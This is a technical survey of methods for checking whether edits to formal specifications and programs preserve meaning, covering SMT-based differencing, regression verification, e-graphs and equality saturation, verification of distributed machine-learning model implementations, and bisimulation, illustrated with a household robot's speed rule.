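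One reason to expect small witnesses is that many programs do much the same thing to a large input as to a smaller one. *Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) uses this to prove that certain programs that search or modify data structures fail on some small input if they fail at all. The paper notes that it would be strange for a five-line routine for deleting an item from a list to work for every list of up to 1,007 items and fail at 1,008.

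Some specifications can be compared without relying on the hypothesis. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* sketches a theorem that gives a threshold scope for certain formulas. If there is no counterexample at the threshold, there is none at any size. For example, suppose every rule in both versions has the form "for any two robots, ..." followed by a condition on those two alone. Any witness then contains two robots that break a rule in one version. If we remove all the other robots, these two still break that rule, and the other version's rules still hold because they held for every pair. Two robots are therefore enough to reveal any difference. This argument doesn't work for the waiting rule, which covers chains of any length, because removing robots can destroy a loop, as it does in the ring of four.

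### Comparing one rule at a time

*Semantic difference analysis for model compositions of class diagrams* (Rumpe, Stachon and colleagues, 2026) compares class diagrams that include additional rules, called invariants, that must always hold. It combines bounded and unbounded searches, and also traces what happened to each rule. In its example, a bank's old model has two invariants: customers have different ID numbers, and no account has a negative balance. The new model requires accounts to have different IDs and each account to have the same ID as its owner. It no longer restricts balances.

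Their tool runs a separate query for each old invariant, looking for an arrangement of objects that satisfies all the new invariants but breaks the old one. For the rule about balances, the solver Z3 finds accounts with a balance of −1. For the rule about customer IDs, it finds nothing and returns an *unsat core*, a set of requirements that cannot all hold together. Apart from the negated old rule, the core consists of the two new rules about IDs and the one-to-one link between customers and accounts, so these three together imply the old rule. A reviewer can therefore see that the new version still enforces the old ID rule in a different form but no longer enforces the balance rule.

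In a case study, Rumpe and colleagues rewrote the invariants of an access-control model so that a code generator could read them. The tool found that the rewrite had changed the model's meaning. The causes were a typo in a role's name, a missing negation and a forgotten invariant. Each witness corresponded to one of the affected rules, so the mistakes were easy to locate even though some witnesses contained up to 26 objects.

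Z3 usually ruled out a difference quickly when the number of objects was unlimited, and found one quickly when the number was fixed. The fastest configuration tried the unlimited search for ten seconds and then, if necessary, a bounded search of up to 1,000 objects. It completed the case study in about a minute. But if the unlimited search times out and no difference exists, the bounded search has to try every size up to the limit, and it still can't establish that the versions are equivalent.

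On artificial diagrams, running time rose from 1.9 seconds for 11 classes to an hour for 110. Each old invariant has its own query, so running the queries on several machines should shorten this.

The unlimited search in this configuration also assumes that every class has at least one object. If an edit deleted the rule "there is at least one supervisor", the search would still exclude companies without supervisors, so the edit could appear to leave the specification's meaning unchanged.

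### Reusing what the edit did not touch

Most edits leave most of a specification unchanged. *Regression verification* uses the same fact about programs to prove that a new version behaves the same as the old one without reanalysing all the code. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes et al., 2026) credits the Regression Verification Tool (RVT) with pioneering a modular form of it. RVT matches each function in the old version with its counterpart in the new one. After proving two matched functions equivalent, it replaces both with the same placeholder when it compares the functions that call them. The comparison assumes only that the placeholder gives equal outputs for equal inputs.

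The same method works for specifications. Suppose the robot's rule is "if near, then v ≤ limit(floor)", where "limit" has a long definition that gives a safe speed for each type of floor. An editor changes the rule to "if v > limit(floor), then not near". The solver can replace limit(floor) with an unknown number L in both versions and show that they are equivalent for any L, without using the definition of "limit".

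Placeholders can also cause false alarms. If the editor adds "unless limit(floor) < 0", the solver can set L = −1 and report a difference, although no floor has a negative limit. *Modular Demand-Driven Analysis of Semantic Difference for Program Versions*, by Trostanetski, Grumberg and Kroening, describes a tool that solves this by running the real function on the input the solver found, adding the result to the query and trying again. In one of the paper's examples, two programs differ only if the absolute value of 5 is zero. The edit didn't change the absolute-value function, but the tool still has to analyse part of it to rule out the difference.

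One method starts with the functions whose text has changed and works outwards to the functions that call them. For each function, it records the inputs on which the two versions definitely agree and those on which they definitely differ. If they agree on every input, the change can't affect any caller. If they differ only on negative numbers and a caller passes only positive ones, that caller is unaffected too.

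With this method, Trostanetski and colleagues proved all 16 equivalences in their test set, while RVT proved four and SymDiff proved two. SymDiff compares programs in several languages by translating them into a common one (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, *SymDiff*, 2012). Trostanetski and colleagues chose the test programs to show the benefits of their technique, and they note that the other two tools can prove some equivalences that theirs can't.

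These test programs were small. *Automatically Checking Semantic Equivalence between Versions of Large-Scale C Projects*, by Malík and Vojnar, presents DiffKemp, a tool for comparing releases of the Linux kernel. DiffKemp compiles and simplifies both versions, then compares them one instruction at a time. Where the instructions don't match, it checks whether the difference fits one of a short list of harmless patterns, such as moving code into a separate function, or reversing a condition and swapping its two branches.

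DiffKemp compared five pairs of Red Hat kernel releases, taking 7 to 14 minutes per pair. Each comparison covered 85,000 to 149,000 lines of code. It found that 64% to 83% of the functions that Red Hat tries to keep stable were unchanged in meaning. Malík and Vojnar also ran it on nine versions of a C library. A text comparison listed 1,500 changes between those versions, and by their manual count, 889 of these preserved the library's behaviour. DiffKemp recognised 860 of the 889 and didn't classify any of the other 611 changes as preserving behaviour.

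DiffKemp did worse on more complicated rewrites. Malík and Vojnar examined 42 kernel edits whose descriptions contained the word "factor" or "refactor". Only 20 preserved the kernel's behaviour, and DiffKemp confirmed half of those. It correctly flagged the other 22, many of which added things like safety checks. An author's description of an edit as a refactoring is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is unchanged.

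### When reuse gives the wrong answer

Reuse is valid only if the matched parts are equivalent. Suppose an edit leaves the rule "if near, then v ≤ limit(floor)" alone but raises the limit for wet floors from 2 to 4. A tool that matched the two definitions of "limit" by name and gave them the same placeholder would report that the rule hadn't changed, even though the robot may now pass people twice as fast on a wet floor. The tool has to compare the definitions first and then recheck everything that depends on a changed definition, even if its text is the same.

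Malík and Vojnar faced this problem in the kernel, where editing a shared data type can change the compiled code of unedited functions. For example, adding a name to the middle of a numbered list of constants changes all the later numbers. DiffKemp compares the names instead of the numbers, so it treats this change as harmless. Malík and Vojnar acknowledge that this treatment could be wrong for a program that used the numbers directly, but they consider such programs rare.

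If every part of a specification is equivalent to its old version, the whole is too, but making a part stricter can make the whole looser, and vice versa. For instance, shortening "near" from two metres to one makes the definition stricter but the speed rule looser. A change to one part may also have no effect on the whole, as when the limit near people rises from 3 to 5 but another rule already limits the robot to 3 everywhere. So a tool can stop once it shows that a changed part is equivalent to the old one, but if the part differs, it also has to check the rules that use it.

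Many of these tools also compare the two versions only on inputs where both finish running, so they wouldn't detect an edit that made the robot's safety check run forever in some situation.

### Partial contracts and saved proofs

A function can change without affecting the code that uses it. Charalambous and colleagues give the example of a function that should reduce both the width and the height of a box. The old version has a bug and reduces only the width, which the edit fixes. Another function uses the resulting box but reads only its width, so that function's results stay the same.

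The proof uses a *contract*, a partial description of what the old function does. Here the contract specifies the new width and leaves the height open. A language model proposes the contract, and a verifier rejects it if the old function doesn't satisfy it. The verifier then compares the new function with the contract, but only on the width. If the contract is true but too vague, the comparison may report a false difference, but it won't miss a real one.

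Charalambous and colleagues tested their equivalence checker on 147 pairs of programs labelled equivalent and 125 labelled different. It never wrongly proved two programs equivalent, and it exposed nine pairs that the benchmark's creators had mislabelled as equivalent. On another set of 51 small programs, three language models each produced usable contracts for 36 to 40. Asking the models to make the contracts more precise rarely helped. A proof of equivalence covers only the parts of the output that the verifier compared. For example, if the verifier didn't compare a box's height, the proof won't cover a function added later that reads the height.

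Engineers can also save a solver's answers and reuse them for later versions. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes a method that decides what to verify again from changes in a program's syntax tree, without considering whether the two versions are equivalent. *Learning to Formulate* (2026), which covers AI agents that optimise code for AI hardware, sets stricter conditions for reuse. Its checker rebuilds the formulas from each changed program and reuses an earlier "unsat" only if the formula, the checker, the specification and the solver's context all match. In a history of 59 program versions, the checker proved 45 correct and left the other 14 unresolved because they stored values in memory in a way it didn't support.

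## Proving equivalence by rewriting: e-graphs and equality saturation

DiffKemp accepts a kernel edit as harmless when it fits one of a short list of patterns. Many harmless edits combine several patterns, and a tool then has to find which patterns to apply and in what order. Equality saturation avoids choosing an order by applying every rewrite rule wherever it fits and keeping all the resulting forms of both versions. It then checks whether the two versions share a form.

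Equality saturation keeps the old forms because a rewrite can destroy something that a later rule needs. As Arbore, Cheung and Willsey explain in *Optimism in Equality Saturation* (2026), most compilers discard the old program at every step, so their results depend on the order of the steps. Storing every form separately would take far too much memory, so equality saturation uses e-graphs.

### How an e-graph stores expressions

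An e-graph consists of e-nodes grouped into e-classes. An e-class is a set of expressions that the rules have shown to be equal. An e-node is an operator, such as "not" or "or", whose arguments are e-classes instead of particular expressions. If C is an e-class, the single e-node "not C" stands for the negation of every expression in C.

This saves a lot of space. In an example from Suciu, Wang and Zhang's *Semantic foundations of equality saturation* (2025), an expression uses an operator f seven times, and a rule allows any f to be replaced with g. The expression can therefore be written in 2⁷ = 128 ways, but the e-graph stores all of them in four e-classes, with seven e-nodes in total.

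When a rule shows that two e-classes are equal, the program merges them. It tracks merges with a *union-find*, a structure in which each e-class either points to another or is its own leader. To merge two e-classes, the program points the leader of one at the leader of the other. To check whether two expressions are equal, it follows the pointers from each expression's e-class to a leader and compares the two leaders.

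One merge can imply others. If "v ≤ 3" equals "slow", then "not v ≤ 3" must equal "not slow". The principle that equal arguments give equal results is called *congruence*. To enforce it after a merge, the program updates the arguments of its e-nodes and merges any two e-classes that now contain the same e-node. It repeats this until no such pairs remain. This step is called *rebuilding*, and it always finishes because each merge leaves fewer e-classes. *egg* (2020), which presents a widely used e-graph library, made equality saturation much faster by rebuilding once after many merges rather than after each one.

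Equality saturation repeats three steps:

1. Find every place in the e-graph where the left side of a rule matches.
2. For each match, add the right side of the rule and merge it with what the left side matched.
3. Rebuild.

The e-graph is *saturated* when a round adds nothing new. Most programs also stop at a limit on time or size.

### Merging two versions of the robot's rule

Write "slow" for "v ≤ 3", and suppose that an engineer changes "if near, then slow" to "if not slow, then not near". Three rules are enough to prove the versions equivalent:

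- "if a, then b" equals "not a, or b"
- "not not a" equals "a"
- "a or b" equals "b or a"

The e-graph starts with six e-classes, one for each version and one for each of their parts. The table shows how they change.

| E-class | At the start | Added in round 1 | Added in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | near | | |
| S | slow | | not S′ (from D) |
| N′ | not N | | |
| S′ | not S | | |
| Old | if N, then S | N′ or S | S or N′ |
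| New | if S′, then N′ | D or N′ | N′ or D |
| D | | not S′ | merges with S |

In round 1, the first rule matches both versions. For the new version it produces "not not slow, or not near", which needs a new e-class, D, for "not not slow". In round 2, the double-negation rule merges D with S, and the third rule swaps the two sides of each "or". Rebuilding then replaces D with S everywhere, so the new version's "D or N′" becomes "S or N′". The old version already contains that e-node, so the two versions merge. Round 3 adds nothing, so the e-graph is saturated, with five e-classes and nine e-nodes.

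These nine e-nodes represent infinitely many expressions. S now contains "not S′" and S′ contains "not S", so S includes "slow", "not not slow", "not not not not slow" and so on.

### What a merge proves

If the engineer had written "if v > 3, then not near", the three rules would not have been enough. None of them relates "v ≤ 3" to "v > 3", so the e-graph would saturate with the two versions in separate e-classes, even though they are equivalent. Adding the rule "x > y equals not x ≤ y" fixes this. An SMT solver doesn't need such a rule because it has a built-in procedure for arithmetic.

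A merge therefore proves that the two versions are equivalent, provided that the rules are correct, but the absence of a merge doesn't prove that they differ. At best, it shows that the rules aren't enough to prove them equal. Even that conclusion requires the conditions that Suciu and colleagues set out: the e-graph must have saturated, every rule must work in both directions, and both sides of each rule must contain the same variables.

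One-way rules can miss equalities that follow from them. Suppose one rule rewrites b to a and another rewrites b to c. Then a and c are equal, but an e-graph that starts with only a and c never creates b, so it never merges them. Letting rules run both ways is usually better for comparing versions, although it makes the e-graph larger.

An e-graph also doesn't give a reviewer a counterexample when two versions fail to merge. A tool can still use the e-graph to try to prove that the new version refines the old one, a one-way relation that holds exactly when "new and old" is equivalent to "new". If these two expressions merge, the edit allows nothing that the old version ruled out. If they don't, the reviewer needs a solver or another method to find out whether it does.

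### Trusting the rules

A rule that replaces "v ≤ 3" with "v < 4" is valid only for whole numbers. If the robot's speed is a real number and the rule is in the list, the e-graph will merge "if near, then v ≤ 3" with "if near, then v < 4", and the tool will miss that the second limit is looser.

A bad rule can also affect parts of a specification that it doesn't mention. The familiar arithmetic rules a/a = 1 and 0/a = 0 both fail when a is zero. If the expression 0/0 appears anywhere in the e-graph, the rules merge it with both 1 and 0, which makes 1 equal to 0. The valid rules x · 1 = x and x · 0 = 0 can then merge every number with 0. By congruence, "v ≤ 3" becomes equal to "v ≤ 10". Arbore and colleagues point out that an e-graph can't always undo a rewrite, so the program may be unable to remove the mistake later.

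One remedy is to apply such rules only where they are valid. *egg* introduced *e-class analysis*, which attaches facts to each e-class, such as the range of its value. In an example that Arbore and colleagues discuss, x is between 0 and 1 and y is between 1 and 2. Simple interval arithmetic puts (x − y)/(x + y) between −2 and 0, and 2x/(x + y) − 1 between −1 and 1. If a rule shows that these expressions are equal, their shared value must lie in both ranges, so it is between −1 and 0. A program can use facts like this to apply a/a = 1 only when a can't be zero. It could likewise apply the rule about "v < 4" only when it has established that v is a whole number.

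Another remedy is to put the condition into the rule. In *Equality saturation theory exploration à la carte*, Pal, Saiki and colleagues (2026) rewrite a/a as "if a is not zero, then 1, otherwise a/a", which is correct for every a. They warn that a single incorrect rule can make a system unsound, and that too few rules prevent it from finding useful equalities.

The Enumo language helps engineers generate rewrite rules instead of writing them all by hand. A typical Enumo program lists many small expressions, evaluates each on sample inputs, and proposes a rule for any two that always agree. A separate checker, such as Z3, then tests each proposal, and the program discards rules that already follow from others. The separate check is essential because the samples can miss differences. For example, "v ≤ 3" and "v < 4" agree on all whole numbers but differ when v is 3.5, so only a checker that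 treats v as a real number would reject the rule.

To find the conditional rule for a/a by trying every expression, Enumo would need an e-graph with more than three million terms, so Pal and colleagues let engineers direct the search towards promising forms. With this guidance, Enumo found rules that could derive 90% of the handwritten rules for Halide, a programming language for image processing. They also added a way for language models to suggest rules, and found that the suggested rules complemented those from the guided search.

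### Getting a proof out of an e-graph

A program can record why it made each merge and later turn these reasons into a proof. For the two versions of the robot's rule, the proof has four steps:

1. "if near, then slow" equals "not near, or slow" (implication)
2. which equals "slow, or not near" (swapping the sides)
3. which equals "not not slow, or not near" (double negation, applied inside the "or")
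4. which equals "if not slow, then not near" (implication, in reverse)

A separate checker can confirm each rewriting step, as with a solver's certificate, so the user doesn't have to trust the e-graph software. A reader can also follow the steps, which is harder with most solver proofs.

*Typed Flexible-Arity Slotted E-Graphs* (Wu and Sullivan, 2026) defines such a proof as a tree built from six kinds of step: an expression equals itself, a basic rule applies, replacing parts of an expression with equal parts gives an equal expression, an equality can be reversed, two equalities can be chained, and an equality can be carried over to a setting with renamed or additional variables.

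A proof of this kind still depends on the rules being correct. A checker that accepts "v ≤ 3 equals v < 4" as a basic rule will accept every proof step that uses it. Wu and Sullivan proved many of their logical rules in Lean, but they haven't shown that their Java program implements these rules exactly.

### When saturation never ends

Some correct rules make an e-graph grow forever. The rule "a ≤ b equals a + 1 ≤ b + 1" turns "v ≤ 3" into "v + 1 ≤ 3 + 1", then "v + 1 + 1 ≤ 3 + 1 + 1", and so on. The comparisons are all equal, but v, v + 1 and v + 1 + 1 are different numbers, so each needs its own e-class. The double-negation rule doesn't have this problem because "not not slow" goes back into the e-class of "slow".

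Suciu and colleagues proved that it is undecidable whether saturation terminates, even for a single starting e-graph. They also found a condition, *weak term acyclicity*, that a program can check by inspecting the rules and that guarantees termination from any starting e-graph. Roughly, it forbids rules from supplying each other with new material in an endless cycle. They showed too that if the complete result is finite, saturation always reaches it in finitely many rounds. This isn't obvious, because each round adds e-nodes but rebuilding can remove some.

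Pal and colleagues report that saturation is rare in practice, so most programs stop at a limit. If two versions are still separate at that point, another round might have merged them, so a checker should answer "unknown".

For some rule lists, the growth is predictable. *Parameterized Complexity of Running an E-Graph* (University of Washington PLSE group, 2025) analyses the compiler eggcc and concludes that the e-graph grows with the square of the number of rules and never exceeds 1,000 times the size of the original program. A bound like this would let a team choose a limit in advance without guessing.

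### Reordered conditions and renamed variables

Reordering is one of two kinds of harmless edit that take a surprising amount of computation to check. If a specification joins n conditions with "and", the rules for regrouping and swapping them eventually create an e-class for every non-empty subset of the conditions, and an e-node for every way to divide a subset into a left and a right part. Wu and Sullivan give the totals as 2ⁿ − 1 e-classes and 3ⁿ + 1 − 2ⁿ⁺¹ e-nodes.

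| Conditions | E-classes | E-nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 57,002 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 3.5 billion |

A specification with 20 safety conditions is not unusual, so these two rules alone could use up all the memory. Storing the conditions as a set, which has no order or duplicates, avoids this because all 20 fit in one e-node. Addition needs a *bag*, which ignores order but counts repeats, because 3 + 3 isn't 3. The talk *Omelets Need Onions* (PLDI, 2025) discusses how to combine special-purpose structures like these with general rewriting.

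The other edit that takes a lot of computation is renaming a *bound variable*, such as the p in "for every person p, if p is near, then v ≤ 3". Changing p to q throughout doesn't affect the meaning, but an e-graph that stores plain names treats the two rules as different. A common fix is to replace each bound variable with a *De Bruijn index*, a number found by counting outwards from the variable to the phrase that introduces it. Both rules then become "for every person, if 0 is near, then v ≤ 3".

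De Bruijn indices have their own drawback. Placing "p is near" inside another "for every" changes the index of p from 0 to 1, so the e-graph has to store the same condition twice. *Slotted E Graphs* (PLDI 2024) explains that rewriting can also force the program to shift the indices, which can make the e-graph much larger. Swapping two variables is also a problem because their indices trade places even when the meaning stays the same, as in "for every person p and room r" and "for every room r and person p".

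In *Slotted E-Graphs*, Kœhler and Steuwer (2025) describe bound variables as an important open problem and propose building them into the e-graph. In a *slotted e-graph*, an e-class can have blanks, called slots, in place of its variables. For example, "_ is near" is a single e-class, and each use records which variable fills the slot. Other researchers are trying different designs. *Categorical E-Graphs for Lambda Calculi* (2025) represents expressions as diagrams, and the talk *Lifting E-Graphs* (PLDI, 2026) describes variables as "quite subtle and easy to get wrong".

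### A test on students' Alloy specifications

Wu and Sullivan tested whether slots and sets help in comparing real specifications. They used Alloy4Fun, a collection of students' attempts at exercises in Alloy. Each exercise has a reference answer, and each attempt is labelled as correct or as permitting too much, too little or both. They paired attempts with reference answers and removed 4,482 pairs with identical syntax trees. This left 61,598 pairs, with 19,212 labelled correct and 42,386 incorrect.

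One of their examples concerns a social network. In the first version, if a user sees a photo, then, if the photo isn't an advert, either somebody the user follows posted it or it is an advert. The second version leaves out "if the photo isn't an advert" and uses different variable names. After the program removes the implications from the first version, "it is an advert" appears twice in a list of alternatives. Storing the list as a set removes the duplicate, and slots account for the different variable names.

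Wu and Sullivan compared seven variants of their own program, not other researchers' e-graph systems. They first tested the variants on 5,500 artificial pairs, made by applying 11 kinds of harmless change 500 times each. The variants with slots recognised all 5,500 pairs as equivalent, and those with De Bruijn indices recognised 3,628. The biggest gap was on reordered variables, such as swapping "person p" and "room r", where the variants with De Bruijn indices recognised only 22 of 500 pairs. The program was designed to handle all 11 kinds of change, so the perfect score shows that it works as intended, not that it would recognise most harmless edits.

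The students' attempts were a harder test.

| Variant | Correct attempts matched (of 19,212) | Incorrect attempts matched (of 42,386) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain names | 820 | 0 | 19 s |
| De Bruijn indices | 2,160 | 0 | 19 s |
| Slots | 2,159 | 0 | 20 s |
| Slots with more rewriting | 4,074 | 0 | 24 s |
| Full version with certificates | 4,088 | 0 | 2,684 s |

None of the variants matched an incorrect attempt with a reference answer, which is good evidence that the rules are sound on formulas of this kind. A separate bounded search with Alloy also found no counterexample to any of the 4,088 matches. But even the full version missed 15,124 of the correct attempts, or 79%. If a team had sent every unmatched pair to a reviewer, about a quarter of those pairs would have been equivalent.

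Slots alone made almost no difference here, although they were decisive on the artificial pairs. The large improvement came with the variant that also did more rewriting. Wu and Sullivan caution against crediting any single rule, because the variants differ in several ways, but the result suggests that students rarely just reorder their variables. A team building a checker may therefore gain more from better rules than from better handling of variables.

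Producing the certificates was slow. The full version took 112 times as long as the fastest variant that did the extra rewriting, and it matched only 14 more pairs. Wu and Sullivan attribute the slowdown to their implementation, which repeatedly checks the whole e-graph, rather than to certificates in general. Producing certificates only for pairs that have already merged might be faster.

The fast variant took 24 seconds for all 61,598 pairs with 16 parallel workers, or less than half a millisecond per pair. At that speed, a team could run equality saturation on every edit and use slower methods for the edits it can't decide. However, these were short specifications written by learners, with an average of 27 nodes in their syntax trees. A specification for a working robot would be much longer.

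### Comparing programs and AI models

*HEC* (Yin, Song and colleagues, 2025) applies equality saturation to much larger objects, checking whether a program means the same before and after a compiler rearranges it. Fixed rules work for logic and arithmetic, but not for all changes to loops. For example, a compiler might split a loop of 101 steps into blocks of three, and no fixed rule covers every block size. HEC therefore generates rules to fit the code. It processed more than 100,000 lines in 40 minutes and found two kinds of error in mlir-opt, a widely used compiler tool. One made loops run when they shouldn't, and the other made a program read and write memory in the wrong order.

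*Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents Scalify, a tool that compares two versions of an AI model, one that runs on a single device and one that spreads the work over many chips. Mistakes in the second version often cause no crash. For example, a table of numbers may have the right shape but the wrong order of entries, so the model runs but performs worse. Scalify puts both versions' operations into one e-graph and checks whether the final outputs merge.

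Scalify verified Llama-3.1-405B, which has 126 layers, in 2 minutes 37 seconds on an ordinary six-core processor. It compares one layer at a time and reuses the result for layers with the same structure. Without this division, it ran out of resources even on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Scalify detected 17 of 19 known bugs and found five new ones in Amazon's software. Zulkifli and colleagues state that it is sound but can fail to verify a correct model, partly because it can miss equalities that span two layers. Its soundness depends on 25 general rules, handwritten in about 6,500 lines of code.

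*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) presents Emerge, a tool that compares two independent implementations of the same model without hand-written rules. Emerge runs both implementations and looks for intermediate results that agree to within about 1%, then proposes a rule that would explain the agreement. One such rule is that cutting a table into pieces of width 512 is the same as cutting it into three equal pieces. This holds only if the table is 3 × 512 wide, so Emerge adds that condition to the rule and proves it with an SMT solver.

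For operations that a solver can't analyse, Emerge only tests the proposed rule on random inputs, so it can declare two programs equivalent using rules that nobody has proved. It also derives these rules from the two programs it is comparing. If the programs differ only on rare inputs that the tests miss, Emerge may adopt a rule that hides the difference. It still detected 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new issues that developers later confirmed. For a safety specification, a reviewer would want to see which rules had passed only random tests, and Emerge makes its rules and their test results available.

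### Merging versions that have diverged

In the mailing-list thread that Dougherty started, Dalrymple described how e-graphs could help merge two versions that different people had edited separately. A program would treat each person's edit as a series of rewrites to their last common version. It would then look for a form of each version to which it could apply the other person's rewrites so that both results ended up in the same e-class.

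Suppose the common version is "if near, then v ≤ 3". One editor rewords it as "if v > 3, then not near", and another lowers the limit to 2. Git reports a conflict because both editors changed the same line. The second edit doesn't fit the reworded rule directly, because that rule no longer contains "v ≤ 3", but it does fit the original wording, which is in the same e-class. Applying it there gives "if near, then v ≤ 2". Applying the first editor's rewording to the second editor's version gives "if v > 2, then not near". With the rule that links > to ≤, these two results merge, so the program can accept either one.

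A merge can still be unsafe when both orders of edits give the same result. In the earlier example, two editors each delete one of two overlapping speed rules. Neither rule remains whichever deletion comes first, so the two results agree. The merged version must still be compared with the versions it came from.

Dalrymple didn't expect his programme to need this, but he thought combining e-graphs with his database-like way of storing models might still be worthwhile because it could help turn models into fast programs.

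## Comparing behaviour over time: traces, simulation and bisimulation

The robot's speed rule applies to one state at a time. A controller or a world model also describes how a system gets from one state to the next. Two versions can allow exactly the same sequences of events but differ in which events can come next from the states they reach along the way.

Such a description usually takes the form of a *labelled transition system*, which consists of states, actions and transitions. Each transition leads from one state to another by an action. Suppose P is a controller for the household robot that offers both "continue" and "stop" after "start". An engineer rewrites it as Q, in which "start" can lead to either of two states:

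```
P:   p0 --start--> p1      p1 --continue--> p2
                           p1 --stop------> p3

Q:   q0 --start--> q1      q1 --continue--> q3
     q0 --start--> q2      q2 --stop------> q4
```

In P, "stop" is always available after "start". In Q it isn't, because the robot may end up in q1, which offers only "continue".

### Three ways to compare P and Q

A *trace* is a sequence of actions that a system can perform from its initial state. P and Q have the same four traces: the empty sequence, "start", "start, continue" and "start, stop". If behaviours are defined as traces, P and Q are equivalent.

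*Simulation* compares the systems step by step. One state simulates another if it can copy each of the other's steps and reach a state that simulates the other's new state. P simulates Q, because p1 can copy whatever q1 or q2 does. Q doesn't simulate P, because when P takes its first step, Q has to move to q1 or q2, and neither can copy both of p1's options, so Q is stricter than P by this comparison.

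A *bisimulation* is a matching of states in which each state can copy every step of its partner, and the resulting states are partners too. Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation matches their initial states. Bisimilarity can also be described as a game. In each round, an attacker chooses either system and makes a step in it, and a defender must make a step with the same action in the other. The systems are bisimilar if the defender can always reply.

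In the simulation game, the attacker has to stay in one system throughout, so two systems can simulate each other without being bisimilar. Let R be P with one extra transition, so that "start" can also lead to a state r that offers only "continue". R can simulate P because it contains all of P's transitions, and P can simulate R because p1 offers everything that r does. But in the bisimulation game, the attacker can take "start" to r in R, which forces the defender to move to p1 in P. The attacker then switches to P and takes "stop", which the defender can't match from r.

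The table adds a harmless edit, S, in which "start" leads to either of two states that both offer "continue" and "stop".

| Edit | Traces | Simulation | Bisimulation | "Stop" always available after "start"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | equivalent | stricter | different | no |
| P to R | equivalent | equivalent | different | no |
| P to S | equivalent | equivalent | equivalent | yes |

### Partition refinement

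A program can decide whether two finite systems are bisimilar by *partition refinement*. It puts all the states into one group, then splits a group whenever some of its members can take an action into a particular group and others can't. For P and Q, it produces these groups:

| Round | Groups |
|---|---|
| 0 | {p0, p1, p2, p3, q0, q1, q2, q3, q4} |
| 1 | {p0, q0}, {p1}, {q1}, {q2}, {p2, p3, q3, q4} |
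| 2 | {p0}, {q0}, {p1}, {q1}, {q2}, {p2, p3, q3, q4} |

Round 1 separates the states by the actions they offer. In round 2, "start" leads from p0 to the group of p1, but from q0 to the groups of q1 and q2, so the program separates p0 and q0. A third round changes nothing, so the program stops. The initial states are in different groups, so P and Q are not bisimilar.

For a system with n states and m transitions, the original method by Paris Kanellakis and Scott Smolka takes time proportional to m × n. Robert Paige and Robert Tarjan reduced this to m × log n. As Jansen, Groote and colleagues (2019) explain in *A simpler O(m log n) algorithm for branching bisimilarity*, the faster method's work is proportional only to the smaller part of each group it splits. A state can be in the smaller part at most log₂ n times, because its group shrinks by at least half each time. With a million states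 and ten million transitions, this reduces the number of steps from about 10¹³ to about 200 million.

Using many processors at once helps up to a point. *A linear parallel algorithm to compute bisimulation and relational coarsest partitions* (2021) presents a linear-time method that runs on graphics chips. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (2022) proves that no parallel method based on partition refinement can do better than linear time in the worst case.

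Bisimulation is the strictest of the three relations but the easiest to check, as with some Petri nets. Checking simulation takes time proportional to m × n, and comparing traces is PSPACE-complete.

### Finding a formula that separates two versions

Matthew Hennessy and Robin Milner showed in 1980 that bisimilarity has an exact counterpart in logic. The formulas of *Hennessy–Milner logic* have four forms:

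- "true", which holds in every state
- ⟨a⟩φ, which holds if some a-step leads to a state where φ holds
- "not φ"
- "φ and ψ"

The Hennessy–Milner theorem states that two states of a finite system are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same formulas. It also holds for infinite systems in which each state has only finitely many next steps. This formula separates P from Q:

not ⟨start⟩ not ⟨stop⟩ true

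The formula means that every "start" leads to a state where "stop" is available, so it holds in P and fails in Q. It contains one observation inside another, which matches the two rounds that partition refinement needed. *Computing minimal distinguishing Hennessy-Milner formulas is NP-hard, but variants are tractable* (Martens and Groote, 2023) describes the general rule that two states remain in the same group after k rounds exactly when no formula with at most k nested observations separates them.

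One direction of the theorem is straightforward. If two states are bisimilar, each can copy any step that a formula mentions, so the formula has the same truth value in both. The proof of the other direction shows how to build a separating formula. In P, "start" leads to p1, while in Q it leads to q1 or q2. The formula "⟨stop⟩ true" separates p1 from q1, and "⟨continue⟩ true" separates p1 from q2. Joining the two and putting "start" in front gives

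⟨start⟩ (⟨stop⟩ true and ⟨continue⟩ true)

which holds in P and fails in Q. For larger systems, a program repeats this construction, working from the later steps back to the initial states.

When two versions have the same traces but still differ in behaviour, a separating formula, which is true of one and false of the other, shows the difference. Martens and Groote proved that finding the smallest such formula is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast general method. Deciding whether a trace no longer than the number of states separates two states is NP-complete. But a program can find a separating formula with the fewest nested observations in polynomial time.

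Martens and Groote tested this on a model of the FireWire data connection with 188,568 states and 340,607 transitions. They made five copies, deleted one random transition from each, and computed formulas that separated the copies from the original. The formulas had nesting depths from 18 to 102. An older method by Rance Cleaveland was run ten times on each copy, and its deepest formula for each copy had a depth between 155 and 891. Since Martens and Groote's depths are the smallest possible, no observation of fewer than 102 steps could have revealed one of the deletions. A reviewer would struggle to read a formula that deep, though a tool could present it as moves in the attacker's game.

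### Which guarantees survive an edit

A *safety property* requires that nothing bad ever happens, for example that the robot never continues before it has started. Any violation appears in some finite trace, so a new version that adds no traces keeps all the old version's safety properties about sequences of actions.

It is also enough to show that the old version simulates the new one, because this implies that the old version has all the new one's traces. Simulation usually takes much less computation to check, but the check can fail even when the new version adds no traces. For example, changing Q back to P adds no traces, but the check fails because Q can't simulate P.

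Neither check ensures that "stop" stays available. P simulates both Q and R, so each would pass as a refinement of P, as would a controller that could do nothing at all. Groote and de Vink (2026), in *A Comprehensive History of μCRL and mCRL2*, recall that work on a Philips protocol for infrared remote controls showed in practice that verification based on traces can overlook *deadlocks*, in which a system can do nothing more.

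Bisimulation preserves every requirement that can be expressed in Hennessy–Milner logic, including which options stay open, or in the *modal mu-calculus*, which extends the logic to behaviour that goes on forever. However, any edit that makes a system stricter breaks bisimilarity, even when the edit is an improvement. If an engineer repairs Q by deleting the transition to q1, the robot can always stop after "start", but the new version isn't bisimilar to Q.

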